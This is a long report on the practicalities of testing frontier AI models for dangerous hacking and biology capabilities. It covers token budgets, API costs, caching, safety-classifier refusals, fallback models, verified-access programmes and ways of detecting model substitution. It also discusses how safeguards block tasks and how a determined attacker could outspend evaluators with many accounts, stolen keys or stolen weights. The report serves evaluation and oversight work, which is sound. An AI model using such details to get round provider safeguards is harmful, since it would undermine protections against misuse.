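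A flat curve can also mislead if few attempts are still running. If none of the 31 attempts still running at 20 million tokens had succeeded by 40 million, the chance of success in that stretch could still be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence, and higher if the attempts were all stuck on the same few tasks. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a model has stopped reaching new tasks as the budget grows, but it hasn't yet published a general rule.

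Evaluators can save tokens for the long attempts by repeating tasks less often once their results are settled. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that stops repeating a task when the estimate is precise or stable enough. In trials on public benchmarks, it avoided 57 to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be what the test is meant to find. If the token cap is too low, though, the tool would only give a precise estimate of the score under that cap.

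Irregular suggests another stopping point, the budget at which the average cost per success is lowest. This helps estimate what an attack would cost. But a model may solve its hardest tasks only beyond that point, so evaluators who want to know whether it can solve them at all should test with larger budgets.

### Reporting a curve that is still rising

If the money runs out at 40 million tokens, reporting only a 43% success rate would suggest that the evaluator had found the model's limit. A better report would give 43% as a lower bound and state that the rate was rising by about 5 points with each doubling of the token budget and that 20 attempts were still running. It should also include the whole curve of success rate against token budget, since a reader worried about a well-funded attacker will care most about the results at the largest budgets.

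The unfinished attempts also give an upper bound on what more tokens alone could have achieved, since the score would have been 63% if all 20 had eventually succeeded. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) similarly recalculates the score as if every AI judge that ran out of tokens before giving a verdict had approved the answer. The range from 43 to 63% covers only these attempts with this scaffold, so fresh attempts or a better scaffold could still produce a higher score.

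An evaluator might extend the curve and predict 48% at 80 million tokens. The report should mark this as a forecast, because AISI is still developing ways to predict high-budget results from runs with smaller budgets. The report should also list the tasks that no attempt solved and show, for each one, whether the token cap ended any of the attempts. If it did, the evaluator doesn't yet know whether the model can do the task. If the agent stopped by itself every time, more tokens alone wouldn't have changed the result.

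Readers need the test's settings to interpret its results, but reports often omit them. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on their main benchmarks, and 42 (69%) gave no token limit. A complete report would state the token limit, which tokens count towards it, any limits on steps or time, the effort level, the compaction threshold, and whether the agent had access to its remaining token count.

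## What rate limits, prices and caching let an evaluator run

A test that allows tens of millions of tokens per attempt can cost more than many outside evaluators have. The bill depends heavily on prompt caching, in which the provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when a customer sends the same text again. In the example below, caching lowers the cost of one long attempt from about $1,260 to $50. With caching, the monthly spending cap on a small account stops the test long before the limit on tokens per minute does.

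### How providers charge for tokens

Providers charge separately for input, which is everything in the request, and output, which is everything the model writes, including reasoning that the customer can't read. Storing text in the cache usually costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and reading it back costs a small fraction of that price. Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* gave these prices per million tokens in late 2026:

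| Model | Input | Writing to the cache | Reading from the cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $10 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $12.50 | $0.25 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $5 | $0.20 | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $10 | $0.40 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10 |

Both companies charge half price for batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and waits for the answers. This suits tests with separate questions. If an evaluator puts 300 virology questions to Fable 5.1 ten times each, and each answer uses 1,500 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, the test costs $1,545 at the standard price and about $770 as a batch.

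Batches don't suit agents, because an agent needs the reply to one request before it can send the next. If each batch took an hour, an agent would need about three weeks to complete 500 steps.

Fast modes do the opposite, charging more for faster output. Anthropic charges double for Fable 5.2's fast mode, which writes up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges double for fast mode and three times the standard price for Ultrafast mode, rising to six times in March 2027. The extra speed may be worth paying for if an evaluator has only a week to test a model or if the task has a time limit. But a fast mode speeds up only the model's writing, so a slow network scan takes just as long.

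### Account tiers and tokens per minute

The spending and rate limits below depend on an account's tier and come from Anthropic's *Rate limits* and OpenAI's *Rate limits*. Anthropic's token limits are for Claude Fable 5.1, which shares them with Fable 5. OpenAI's token limits are for its Astra, Sol and Terra models.

| Tier | Monthly spending limit | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Start | $500 | 500,000 input, 100,000 output |
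| Anthropic Build | $1,000 | 1.5 million input, 300,000 output |
| Anthropic Scale | $200,000 | 4 million input, 800,000 output |
| OpenAI Build | $500 | 1 million |
| OpenAI Launch | $5,000 | 4 million |
| OpenAI Grow | $200,000 | 40 million |

OpenAI automatically moves an account to the Build tier once the customer has bought $5 of credit in total, to Launch at $100 and to Grow at $500. An evaluator can therefore reach the top tier by buying $500 of credit.

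Anthropic assigns tiers according to an account's history and standing. New organisations may start in a lower tier called Evaluation, which is unrelated to safety testing. Anthropic's *I'm encountering 429 errors* says that customers can ask for a higher tier once they are using at least half of their current limits. A group that opens an account on the day of a model's release may therefore have to spend time on preliminary runs before it can begin the main test. Anthropic can also arrange a custom tier with no monthly cap.

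These limits have risen quickly. In September 2025, the software developer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic's top tier allowed 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens per minute. Anthropic's Start tier now has the same limits for Opus 5.5.

The providers also count tokens differently. Anthropic doesn't count text read from the cache towards the input limit, so agents that resend a long history can use much less of that limit by caching it. OpenAI's guide mentions no such exemption, so evaluators should plan as if cached tokens count towards its limit.

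OpenAI also counts each request as the larger of its estimated length and the customer's cap on the reply. With a reply cap of 128,000 tokens, an account on OpenAI's Build tier can send only seven short requests per minute. Evaluators who raise the cap to avoid cut-off replies may therefore hit the rate limit. Anthropic counts only the output tokens the model actually writes.

Even an account within its limits can get an error if its traffic grows too quickly. Above 1 million input tokens per minute, OpenAI advises customers to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Going from 1 million to 40 million at that pace takes about two and a half hours. Failed requests count towards OpenAI's limit, so 50 agents that all retry immediately can keep one another blocked. Having each agent wait for the time given in the error message, plus a small random delay, helps prevent this.

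If a task has a time limit, the scaffold should stop the clock while the agent waits for the API, or at least log the waiting time so the evaluator can rerun the affected attempts.

### The bill for 1,000 long attempts

Consider an agent running on Claude Fable 5.1 that takes 500 steps at a capture-the-flag task. Each step adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, 500 written by the model and 500 from the output of its command. The second request contains 1,000 tokens of history, the third contains 2,000, and the last contains 499,000. In total, the scaffold sends

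1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 499) = 124.75 million input tokens.

At $10 per million, this costs about $1,250. With caching, each request reads the older history from the cache and writes only the newest 1,000 tokens to it. At the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), the attempt costs:

| | Million tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading from the cache | 124.25 | $0.25 | $31.06 |
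| Writing to the cache | 0.5 | $12.50 | $6.24 |
| Output | 0.25 | $50 | $12.50 |
| Total | | | $49.80 |

A test with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each would cost about $50,000 with caching and $1.26 million without it.

With caching, the rate limits would allow this test to finish quickly. The 1,000 attempts would use 250 million output tokens and about 500 million input tokens that count towards the limit. On the Scale tier, the output limit is the tighter of the two, and the test would take a little over five hours. On the Start tier, it would take 42 hours if the evaluator can run 50 attempts at once and each step takes 15 seconds. Without caching, the input limit would make the test take 22 days on the Scale tier and 173 days on the Start tier.

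The spending caps are a much bigger obstacle. The test would take more than eight years on the Start tier, where an account can pay for ten attempts a month, and more than four years on the Build tier. On the Scale tier, it would use a quarter of one month's allowance. An evaluator running a test of this size therefore needs a high enough tier as well as the money.

The same run can cost much more on a model with the same advertised prices. OpenAI also charges $10 for input and $50 for output on GPT-6 Astra, but cached input costs $1. If a request contains more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input and cache prices and multiplies the output price by 1.5. The 500-step attempt then costs about $236, nearly five times as much as on Fable 5.1. Compacting the history every 130,000 tokens would reduce this to roughly $50, but the agent might lose a detail that it needs later. (OpenAI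 has since cut the price of cached input to $0.40 on GPT-6.2 Astra.)

### What stops the cache from working

The cache only works for text that matches an earlier request from the beginning. According to Anthropic, the system looks for a stored copy of the request's opening and, if it finds none, processes the whole request.

A scaffold can easily prevent a cache match by accident, for example by putting the current time or remaining budget at the top of the instructions. Every request then has a new opening, and the evaluator pays to write the whole history to the cache at every step. In the example, input would cost about $1,560, a quarter more than with caching turned off. The scaffold should put anything that changes at the end of the conversation. Anthropic's cache diagnostics show where a request stopped matching the previous one.

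Cached text also expires, by default five minutes after the start of the last request that used it, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. If the model takes four minutes to write a reply, the scaffold has about one minute to run the command and send the next request. Suppose an agent with a 400,000-token history starts a password-cracking program that takes six minutes. The cache expires before the program finishes, so the history must be written to it again. This costs $5, compared with $0.10 to read it, and all 400,000 tokens count towards the input limit.

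Anthropic also sells a one-hour cache, which costs twice the input price to write. Using it throughout the example would add about $3.70 to each attempt, so it pays for itself if the agent runs even one slow command late in the attempt. OpenAI's cache lasts at least 30 minutes by default, and a 12-hour version costs 2.5 times the input price.

Requests sent at the same moment can't share a cache, because a cache entry becomes available only after the first response begins, according to Spring (2025), the maker of a software framework that connects programs to Claude. An evaluator who simultaneously sends 40 questions about a 100,000-token laboratory manual would pay $50 on Fable 5.1 to write the manual to the cache 40 times. Sending one question first and the other 39 after its answer begins would cut this to about $2.20.

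Caching may sometimes fail because of a problem on the provider's side. In a July 2026 forum post, *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, a customer reported that GPT-5.6 failed to reuse a shared opening when the questions after it differed, although the same requests worked on GPT-5.5. This was only one customer's test, but evaluators can check any model for the same problem by looking at the token counts in each response. In the 500-step example, over 99% of the input should come from the cache. If the share is much lower in a trial attempt, evaluators have reason to stop before starting the other 999.

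### Prompt caching and saved answers

Repeated attempts remain independent with prompt caching, because the provider reuses its processing of the input but the model still generates a new answer each time.

Some test programs have another kind of cache, which saves the model's answers. When a request repeats, the program returns the saved answer without contacting the provider. This helps when an evaluator needs to fix a scoring error or resume a test after a crash. But if the evaluator asks for ten attempts at the same task, the program may make one attempt and copy it nine times.

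If a model succeeds on 30% of attempts, ten independent attempts would all fail about 3% of the time. A single attempt copied ten times would score zero 70% of the time. The report would then show ten failures, although the evaluator had evidence from only one attempt.

Partial copying is harder to notice. If the program reuses only the first reply, every attempt starts with the same plan, but the later steps may differ enough to make the attempts look independent. Evaluators should turn off saved answers for repeated attempts, or make the program store each attempt separately. They can also compare the provider's bill with the logs, because the provider should charge for every real attempt.

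### Why the same token budget can hold less text

Providers sometimes change the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between models. Anthropic says that Claude 4.7 and later models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than earlier models do. A fixed token limit therefore covers about 77% as much text. A cap of 2.5 million tokens on Claude Opus 4.7 covers the same amount of text as a cap of about 1.9 million on Opus 4.6.

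The effect on an agent depends on how the evaluator counts tokens. If only the model's output counts, the agent can write 23% less before it reaches the cap. If the whole history counts every time the scaffold resends it, the total grows with the square of the number of steps, so the loss is smaller. On a budget of 50 million tokens, an agent can take about 315 steps if each step takes 1,000 tokens, and about 277, or 12% fewer, if each takes 1,300.

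An evaluator who keeps the same token cap for both models therefore allows the newer one less text and may underestimate its progress. The evaluator can correct for this by running a typical transcript through Anthropic's token counter for each model and raising the newer model's cap by the ratio of the two counts. The same problem affects comparisons between different companies' models, which use different tokenizers.

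Prices per token can mislead in the same way. Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but the same text costs about 30% more on Opus 4.7.

### Measuring success per dollar

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by setting the budget in dollars, as Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, did. They tested models on Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges from professional competitions, with three attempts at each. Most models could spend up to $2.10 per attempt, and the agents didn't know about the limit. Kassianik and colleagues then went back through the logs and counted every attempt that had spent more than $0.80 as a failure:

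| Model | Success with $0.80 | Success with the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

Opus 4.8 scores 36 percentage points below GPT-5.5 with the smaller budget and 20 points below it with the larger one. An evaluator who could run only the smaller-budget test would have underestimated Opus 4.8's larger-budget score by nearly 19 points and GPT-5.5's by less than 3, so no single correction factor would have fixed both scores.

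Extra money helped less on a defensive task, in which agents searched security records to work out how an attack had happened. Raising DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that the extra spending often paid for more searches after the agent had missed the important record.

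The researchers also controlled their overall spending by cutting off attempts that exceeded a cost limit and scoring them as failures. They gave DeepSeek v4 Pro only $0.75 per attempt on Cybench, where it scored 43.9%. They warn against concluding that a larger budget wouldn't help the model, because its logs contain almost no spending above $0.80. Even $2.10 is small compared with the $50 attempt above, so the study provides little evidence about attacks that take hundreds of steps.

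Six of MiniMax M3's 117 attempts ended because of timeouts or other API faults, and Kassianik and colleagues counted them as failures. Leaving them out would raise the model's score from 76.5% to about 81%. Counting them makes sense for measuring how well the service works, but an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do should rerun such attempts.

Under a dollar budget, a caching fault reduces the number of steps an agent can take. With a limit of $50 on Fable 5.1, the agent in the earlier example can complete 500 steps if caching works and about 98 if it doesn't. Kassianik and colleagues found that cache misses varied from run to run on the models they reached through OpenRouter. A report that uses dollar limits should therefore give the token counts, the share of input read from the cache and the date of the prices.

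### Who can outspend an evaluator

Attackers also pay for tokens, which is a reason to take an affordable test seriously. If a $50,000 test finds nothing, a casual criminal with $200 is unlikely to do better by repeating the same attempts.

But an attacker can spend their whole budget on one task, while an evaluator has to cover many. In the example, $50,000 pays for ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. If the model has a 0.5% chance of completing a particular task on each attempt, the evaluator has about a 5% chance of seeing it succeed on that task. An attacker who spends the same $50,000 on 1,000 attempts at that task has a more than 99% chance of at least one success. This assumes the attacker can recognise a success and keep trying without getting caught.

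Spending caps may not stop such an attacker. An attacker with 100 accounts on Anthropic's Start tier could spend $50,000 a month, although opening that many undetected might be difficult. A stolen key lets the attacker spend another customer's money, and an attacker who has stolen the weights pays only for computers. Large companies can also buy more capacity than the normal tiers allow. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* offers enterprise customers guaranteed capacity on top of their rate limits, even at peak demand. Providers can run their own models without these limits, so they are in the best position to carry out the largest tests.

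Only very large discounts help evaluators much. Anthropic says academic and research discounts might be available, but its API has no free tier and new accounts get no free credit. In the example, a 50% discount would still leave a bill of $25,000. An evaluator who received $1,000 in credits could make 20 attempts, enough to try two tasks ten times each.

Specialised models can cost more. OpenAI charges $20 for input and $100 for output on GPT-6 Cyber, which it offers to approved security professionals. At those prices, the 500-step attempt would cost about $286 before any surcharge for long requests, and 1,000 attempts would exceed the monthly limit on OpenAI's highest standard tier.

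Falling prices help more. The 500-step attempt would have cost about $143 on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when cached input cost $1 per million tokens. It cost $50 on Fable 5.1 in September and $40 on Fable 5.2 in November. The cost fell 72% in five months, while the model also improved. Prices can also fall after a model's release. OpenAI, for example, cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% three weeks after launching it.

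Suppose that the cost of getting the same performance falls tenfold every year. The number of years until a test becomes affordable is then

log₁₀(current cost / available money).

If costs fell tenfold a year, an evaluator with $5,000 could afford a $50,000 test after a year, and one with $1,000 could afford it after about 20 months. Costs fell faster than this assumed rate from June to November, at a pace of more than 20-fold a year, but most of that fall came from a single cut in the price of cached input, which Anthropic may not repeat.

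However, this calculation is for a fixed level of performance, which people can often get more cheaply by switching to a newer model. An evaluator who wants to test the most capable model at release still has to pay that model's price, and newer models can make use of larger token budgets. An evaluator who can't afford the test could wait a year for it to get cheaper, but attackers would get the same performance at the lower price, and those with less money than the evaluator may be able to afford an attack within a year or two.

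An evaluator with little money can learn something about expensive attacks by testing fewer tasks. Thirty full-length attempts on Fable 5.1, three at each of the ten most important tasks, would cost about $1,500. On Anthropic's Build tier, the evaluator would have to spread them over two calendar months. Thirty attempts are too few to measure a success rate accurately, but a single success would show that the model can carry out the attack. Running 1,000 attempts and stopping each after 50 steps might never show this.

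## Refusals, fallback models and checking which model answered

An evaluator who can pay for 1,000 attempts still needs the provider to answer the requests. Anthropic and OpenAI block some requests that involve hacking or dangerous biology, and under some settings send them to a weaker model instead. Either can lower a test score even when the model the evaluator meant to test could have done the task.

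### What can stop a test

When the agent in the capture-the-flag task has found the website's flaw and is about to write an exploit, the model itself may refuse, either openly or by making only a weak attempt.

A safety classifier may also intervene. Anthropic's classifiers can decline a request before the model writes anything or cut off an answer partway through. The response usually gives one of five categories:

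- "cyber", for requests that could help with malware or exploits
- "bio", for requests that could help cause biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods
- "frontier_llm", for help with developing competing AI models
- "reasoning_extraction", for asking the model to print its reasoning
- "general_harms", for other areas of the usage policy

Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger any refusal category except "reasoning_extraction". Evaluators who test a model's AI research skills, as METR does, may trigger "frontier_llm". Some refusals fit no named category, so a missing category doesn't prove that the model itself declined.

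OpenAI runs cyber and biology classifiers while GPT-5.6 writes, and they sometimes pause the answer for several seconds. OpenAI acknowledges that the classifiers occasionally block legitimate work.

The provider may also pass the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's API does this only if the customer asks. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a post on a personal blog, OpenAI's coding agent Codex did it automatically in April 2026, sending requests that looked like high-risk hacking to GPT-5.2. Users could see the change in a notice and in the logs. OpenAI's API has different safeguards, so it may not reroute requests in the same way.

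Finally, the provider may suspend the account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models that the company rates High or Critical for cyber risk. If an organisation sends too much suspicious traffic to one of them, OpenAI may withdraw access for seven days, though customers can appeal. Unless the organisation sends a separate identifier for each user, the suspension can apply to all its users, so one team's hacking tests could cut off a whole university.

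### How refusals change the score

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s evaluation software, treats a refusal as an ordinary answer unless the evaluator changes the settings. The agent usually stops and scores zero, which AISI's *Fallbacks* calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Evaluators can make Inspect record refusals as errors instead. They should also set it to continue after an error, because otherwise the first refusal ends the whole test.

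Suppose a model would solve 60 of 100 tasks if it could attempt them all, but a classifier refuses 35 at random. The model solves 60% of the other 65, or 39 tasks. If refusals count as failures, it scores 39%. An evaluator who knew that the refusals were random could divide 39 by 65 to recover the true 60%.

Usually the evaluator knows only that the model solved 39 tasks, failed 26 and never got to finish 35. Without refusals, it might have solved none of those 35 or all of them, so

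share solved ≤ score without refusals ≤ share solved + share refused

and the score would have been between 39% and 74%. Running more tasks won't narrow this range if the classifier keeps refusing the same share. The range also leaves out ordinary sampling error.

Many evaluators would be tempted to drop the refused tasks and report the score on the rest. That works only if the refused tasks are no harder or easier than the others. Here is a test in which the classifier mostly refuses exploit writing, where the model is weaker:

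| Type of task | Tasks | Model would solve | Refused | Solved in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 60 | 48 | 5 | 44 |
| Writing exploits | 40 | 12 | 30 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 35 | 47 |

Dropping the refused tasks gives a score of 47 out of 65, or 72%, which is 12 points too high because mostly easy tasks remain. The test also provides almost no information about exploits, because the classifier refused 30 of the 40 exploit tasks. The model solved 3, so its exploit score could be anywhere from 8% to 83%. That range would be more useful than the overall score to a reader worried about attacks.

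Dropping refusals can also make the score too low. A classifier that reads the model's output may be more likely to block a working exploit than a failed one. If 30 of the 35 blocked attempts would have succeeded, and 30 of the remaining 65 did, the score is 46%, but it would have been 60% without the blocking.

Longer attempts are more likely to be interrupted by a refusal, even if the classifier is equally likely to stop any request. If it stops one request in a thousand, it will interrupt about 5% of 50-step attempts and 39% of 500-step attempts. Since harder tasks tend to take more steps, the evaluator loses a larger share of attempts at them.

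Evaluators should report solved, failed and refused tasks separately for each type of task, along with the range of success rates that the refusals leave possible. To narrow this range much, they need access with fewer refusals, such as a helpful-only model, which some providers give to selected evaluators.

### When another model finishes the task

Anthropic's fallback feature sends a refused request to another Claude model. The customer can name up to three models or let Anthropic choose. Only a classifier's refusal triggers the fallback, so the customer still receives rate-limit and server errors.

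If the fallback model solves 40% of the 35 refused tasks in the first example, the score rises from 39% to 53%. The combined score measures what a customer with fallback turned on would get, but it isn't the score of either model alone.

A long attempt can also switch models partway through. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model that answered. If a request to Claude Fable 5 is refused at step 200 of 500, Claude Opus 4.8 may carry out many of the remaining steps without access to Fable's earlier reasoning. The responses to those steps name Opus 4.8 but lack the marker that records a switch. A scaffold that searches only for the marker would count one fallback even if Opus 4.8 had answered hundreds of requests. Inspect counts responses from the fallback model both with and without the marker.

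For a capability test, evaluators should leave fallback off and record the refusals.

### Charges for refusals and stored prompts

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for refusals that arrive before any output. In September it resumed charging for those in the "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction" categories, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. It chose these categories because it measures few false alarms in them. It didn't include "cyber", which suggests that harmless security work triggers that classifier more often.

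The charge is small for short questions. If the classifier refused all 3,000 requests in the earlier virology test on Fable 5.1, the bill would be $45 instead of $1,545. Refused requests also count towards the rate limits.

Data retention may worry evaluators more, especially those who keep their questions secret. Under its *Covered Models* policy, Anthropic stores prompts and answers from every Fable and Mythos model for at least 30 days to detect misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. It can keep the data longer for a safety investigation, which an evaluator might trigger by sending several hundred hacking tasks.

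Business customers objected, and within three months Anthropic relaxed its data retention rule, as CX Today reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Despite the headline, the exemption is temporary and covers eligible customers using the Fable models for their own internal business applications. Anthropic then plans to let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

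### Access for verified organisations

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic reserves for verified organisations, has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the safeguards by different amounts in three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Two days |
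| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems, exploit development | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, the most severe techniques | None |

An evaluator with Red Team Access could run the same tasks on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and measure how much the safeguards lower the score. If Fable 5.2 scored 39% with 35% refused, and Mythos 5.2 scored 57% with 5% refused, the range of possible scores without refusals would shrink from 39–74% to 57–62%.

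But Anthropic designed the programme for security professionals, and some refusals remain in every tier. By default, members may work only on their own organisation's systems and on independent bug hunting. An evaluator's own practice network seems to qualify, but the tier descriptions don't mention testing Claude itself, so evaluators should ask first. They may also have to change their scaffolds, because the two higher tiers don't allow ordinary API keys and Defense Access will stop accepting them on 15 December 2026.

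For biology, Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, according to George Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

OpenAI began its own scheme in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. The scheme now has two tiers. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, but only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, for advanced security assessments. The tier an evaluator needs depends on the model. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra unless the organisation has Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval.

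After approval, the organisation must still turn Daybreak on for both the project and the request. An evaluator who forgets will test the ordinary product and may report the result as a test with reduced refusals. Running a few tasks with Daybreak on and off should show whether it is working. Some safeguards remain even with Daybreak on, as with Anthropic's programme.

### What the public configuration measures well

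The public API is the right place to test the product with its safeguards. Refusals are real outcomes in that test, so 39% is the correct score. If the relevant customers would turn fallback on, the evaluator should do the same and report the 53%.

The test is more useful if it includes harmless security tasks. A classifier that refuses 90% of dangerous tasks and 2% of harmless ones is working well, while one that refuses 90% of both may just be blocking anything that mentions an exploit. Neither result shows how well the safeguards would work against someone who keeps changing their requests to avoid a refusal.

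### Confirming which model answered

Each response from Anthropic's API includes the name of the model that produced it. Evaluators should log that name for every request, because one attempt can involve several models.

Evaluators should also request an exact model version, because some names are aliases that the provider can point to different models. For example, "gpt-5.6" currently points to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the model an alias points to can change for its cyber models and depends on the customer's approved access, so two evaluators could send the same name and reach different models.

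Unofficial resellers pose a greater risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one that advertised GPT-5 at the official price, but its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. An evaluator who tested that service and found no dangerous capabilities would have learned nothing about GPT-5.

Even an official API's output can change while the model name stays the same. In November 2026, Anthropic listed its text watermark for three models it had released months earlier: Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

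Evaluators can check whether the model changed during a test by asking the same reference questions at the start and end, but this catches only large changes. If the model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in the first week and 74 in the second, the difference could easily be chance.

### Testing whether two APIs serve the same model

Comparing the wording of answers can reveal smaller changes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to an API and to a reference copy of the model. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token, then calculate

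D = similarity within the API's answers + similarity within the reference answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

using averages for each term. For example, if answers within each set match at 12 positions on average, and answers from different sets also match at 12, D is zero. If answers from different sets match at only 9, D is 6. To find out whether chance could produce such a value, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates D.

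Gao and colleagues first tried this on models they had altered themselves, by adding a watermark or by quantising them (storing the weights less precisely to save money). With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one model from one provider, which served four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. The test flagged 11 of the 31 as different from Meta's version, while a false-alarm rate of 5% would explain only one or two. Each check cost less than $1.

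A difference in answers doesn't prove that a provider swapped the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the same model can produce quite different answers on different serving software, even at a reputable provider. In the paper's trials on smaller models, the test rarely detected quantisation.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish model substitution from legitimate differences in how a provider runs the claimed model. A different temperature or hidden instruction shifts all the answers a little, while a substitute model produces some answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to give. The method first adjusts for the overall shift, then counts the answers that remain unusual.

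With 200 requests to each of 26 honest endpoints, *API-TAIL*'s false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When another model answered 10% of the requests, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups. An important failure for evaluators is that it never detected substitution at that rate in one setup where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

*API-TAIL* also needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT-6. For closed models, *KBF* (2026) compares a suspect reseller with the official API, using questions at the edge of what the model knows. This comparison can expose a dishonest reseller but can't detect a change in the official API.

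In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detect changes over time by sending the single letter "x" and recording the log-probabilities of the first token in the reply. They checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 probable changes. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks of one model would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

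*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only text output. It uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely, because a small change in the model can then make one of them stop appearing. The method works best at the lowest possible temperature, which customers can't set on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. By restricting log-probabilities and temperature, providers have also removed the cheapest ways to check whether their strongest models have changed.

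### Retired models

Outsiders can repeat a test only while the model is still available. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after its release. The only available Claude models that accept prefilled answers are Opus 4.5, which Anthropic plans to retire on 22 January 2027, and Haiku 4.5, which has already passed its earliest possible retirement date. Ordinary customers may soon be unable to repeat any Claude experiment that relies on prefill.

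Retiring a model can also leave a false negative uncorrected. If someone develops a much better scaffold in 2027, evaluators won't be able to try it on Sonnet 4.5 through the public API. But Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights, so anyone who stole them could still run the model with the new scaffold.

Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models takes them away from researchers making comparisons. It invites researchers to request continued access to Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 through its External Researcher Access Program. Claude Opus 3 is also available on the API by request, but Anthropic hasn't committed to offering such access for every model. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, so a model Anthropic has retired may still be available on their platforms.

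Evaluators can avoid depending on these routes by using the 60 days' notice to run their main tasks on both the old model and its successor, with the same scaffold and token budget. If they keep the full logs, later researchers can at least check how the old model failed.

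## What researchers learned from fights over access to social media platforms

Like AI evaluators, social media researchers depend on tools controlled by the companies they study. Facebook, Twitter and TikTok have each withdrawn such tools, charged high prices for them or limited the data they return. Some of the official data also turned out to be wrong, and outsiders had trouble noticing. The European Union now gives researchers a legal right to platform data, and that right will extend to part of ChatGPT in January 2027.

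### Tools that companies closed or priced out of reach

In 2020, researchers at New York University (NYU) wanted to know how political advertisers chose their audiences on Facebook. Facebook's public archive contained the ads but left out most of the targeting information, so the researchers asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one.

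Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts on 3 August 2021. Writing for Facebook in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, Clark (2021) accused the project of using "unauthorized means" to collect data and linked the suspension to a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Two days later, in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, the FTC official Levine (2021) told Mark Zuckerberg that the order had not required the suspension and noted that Facebook had since admitted this.

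Facebook could still rely on its terms of service, which ban automated data collection. It also objected that the extension gathered information about people who had never installed it. The researchers replied that they took care not to collect names, user ID numbers or friend lists, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules*.

Facebook offered academics its own data on ads instead. The U.S. Senate's *Letter to Facebook re NYU Ad Observatory* (2021) cites reports that these data covered only the three months before the November 2020 election and left out ads seen by fewer than 100 people. They would therefore omit an ad aimed at 80 voters in one town, even though the NYU team was studying narrow targeting.

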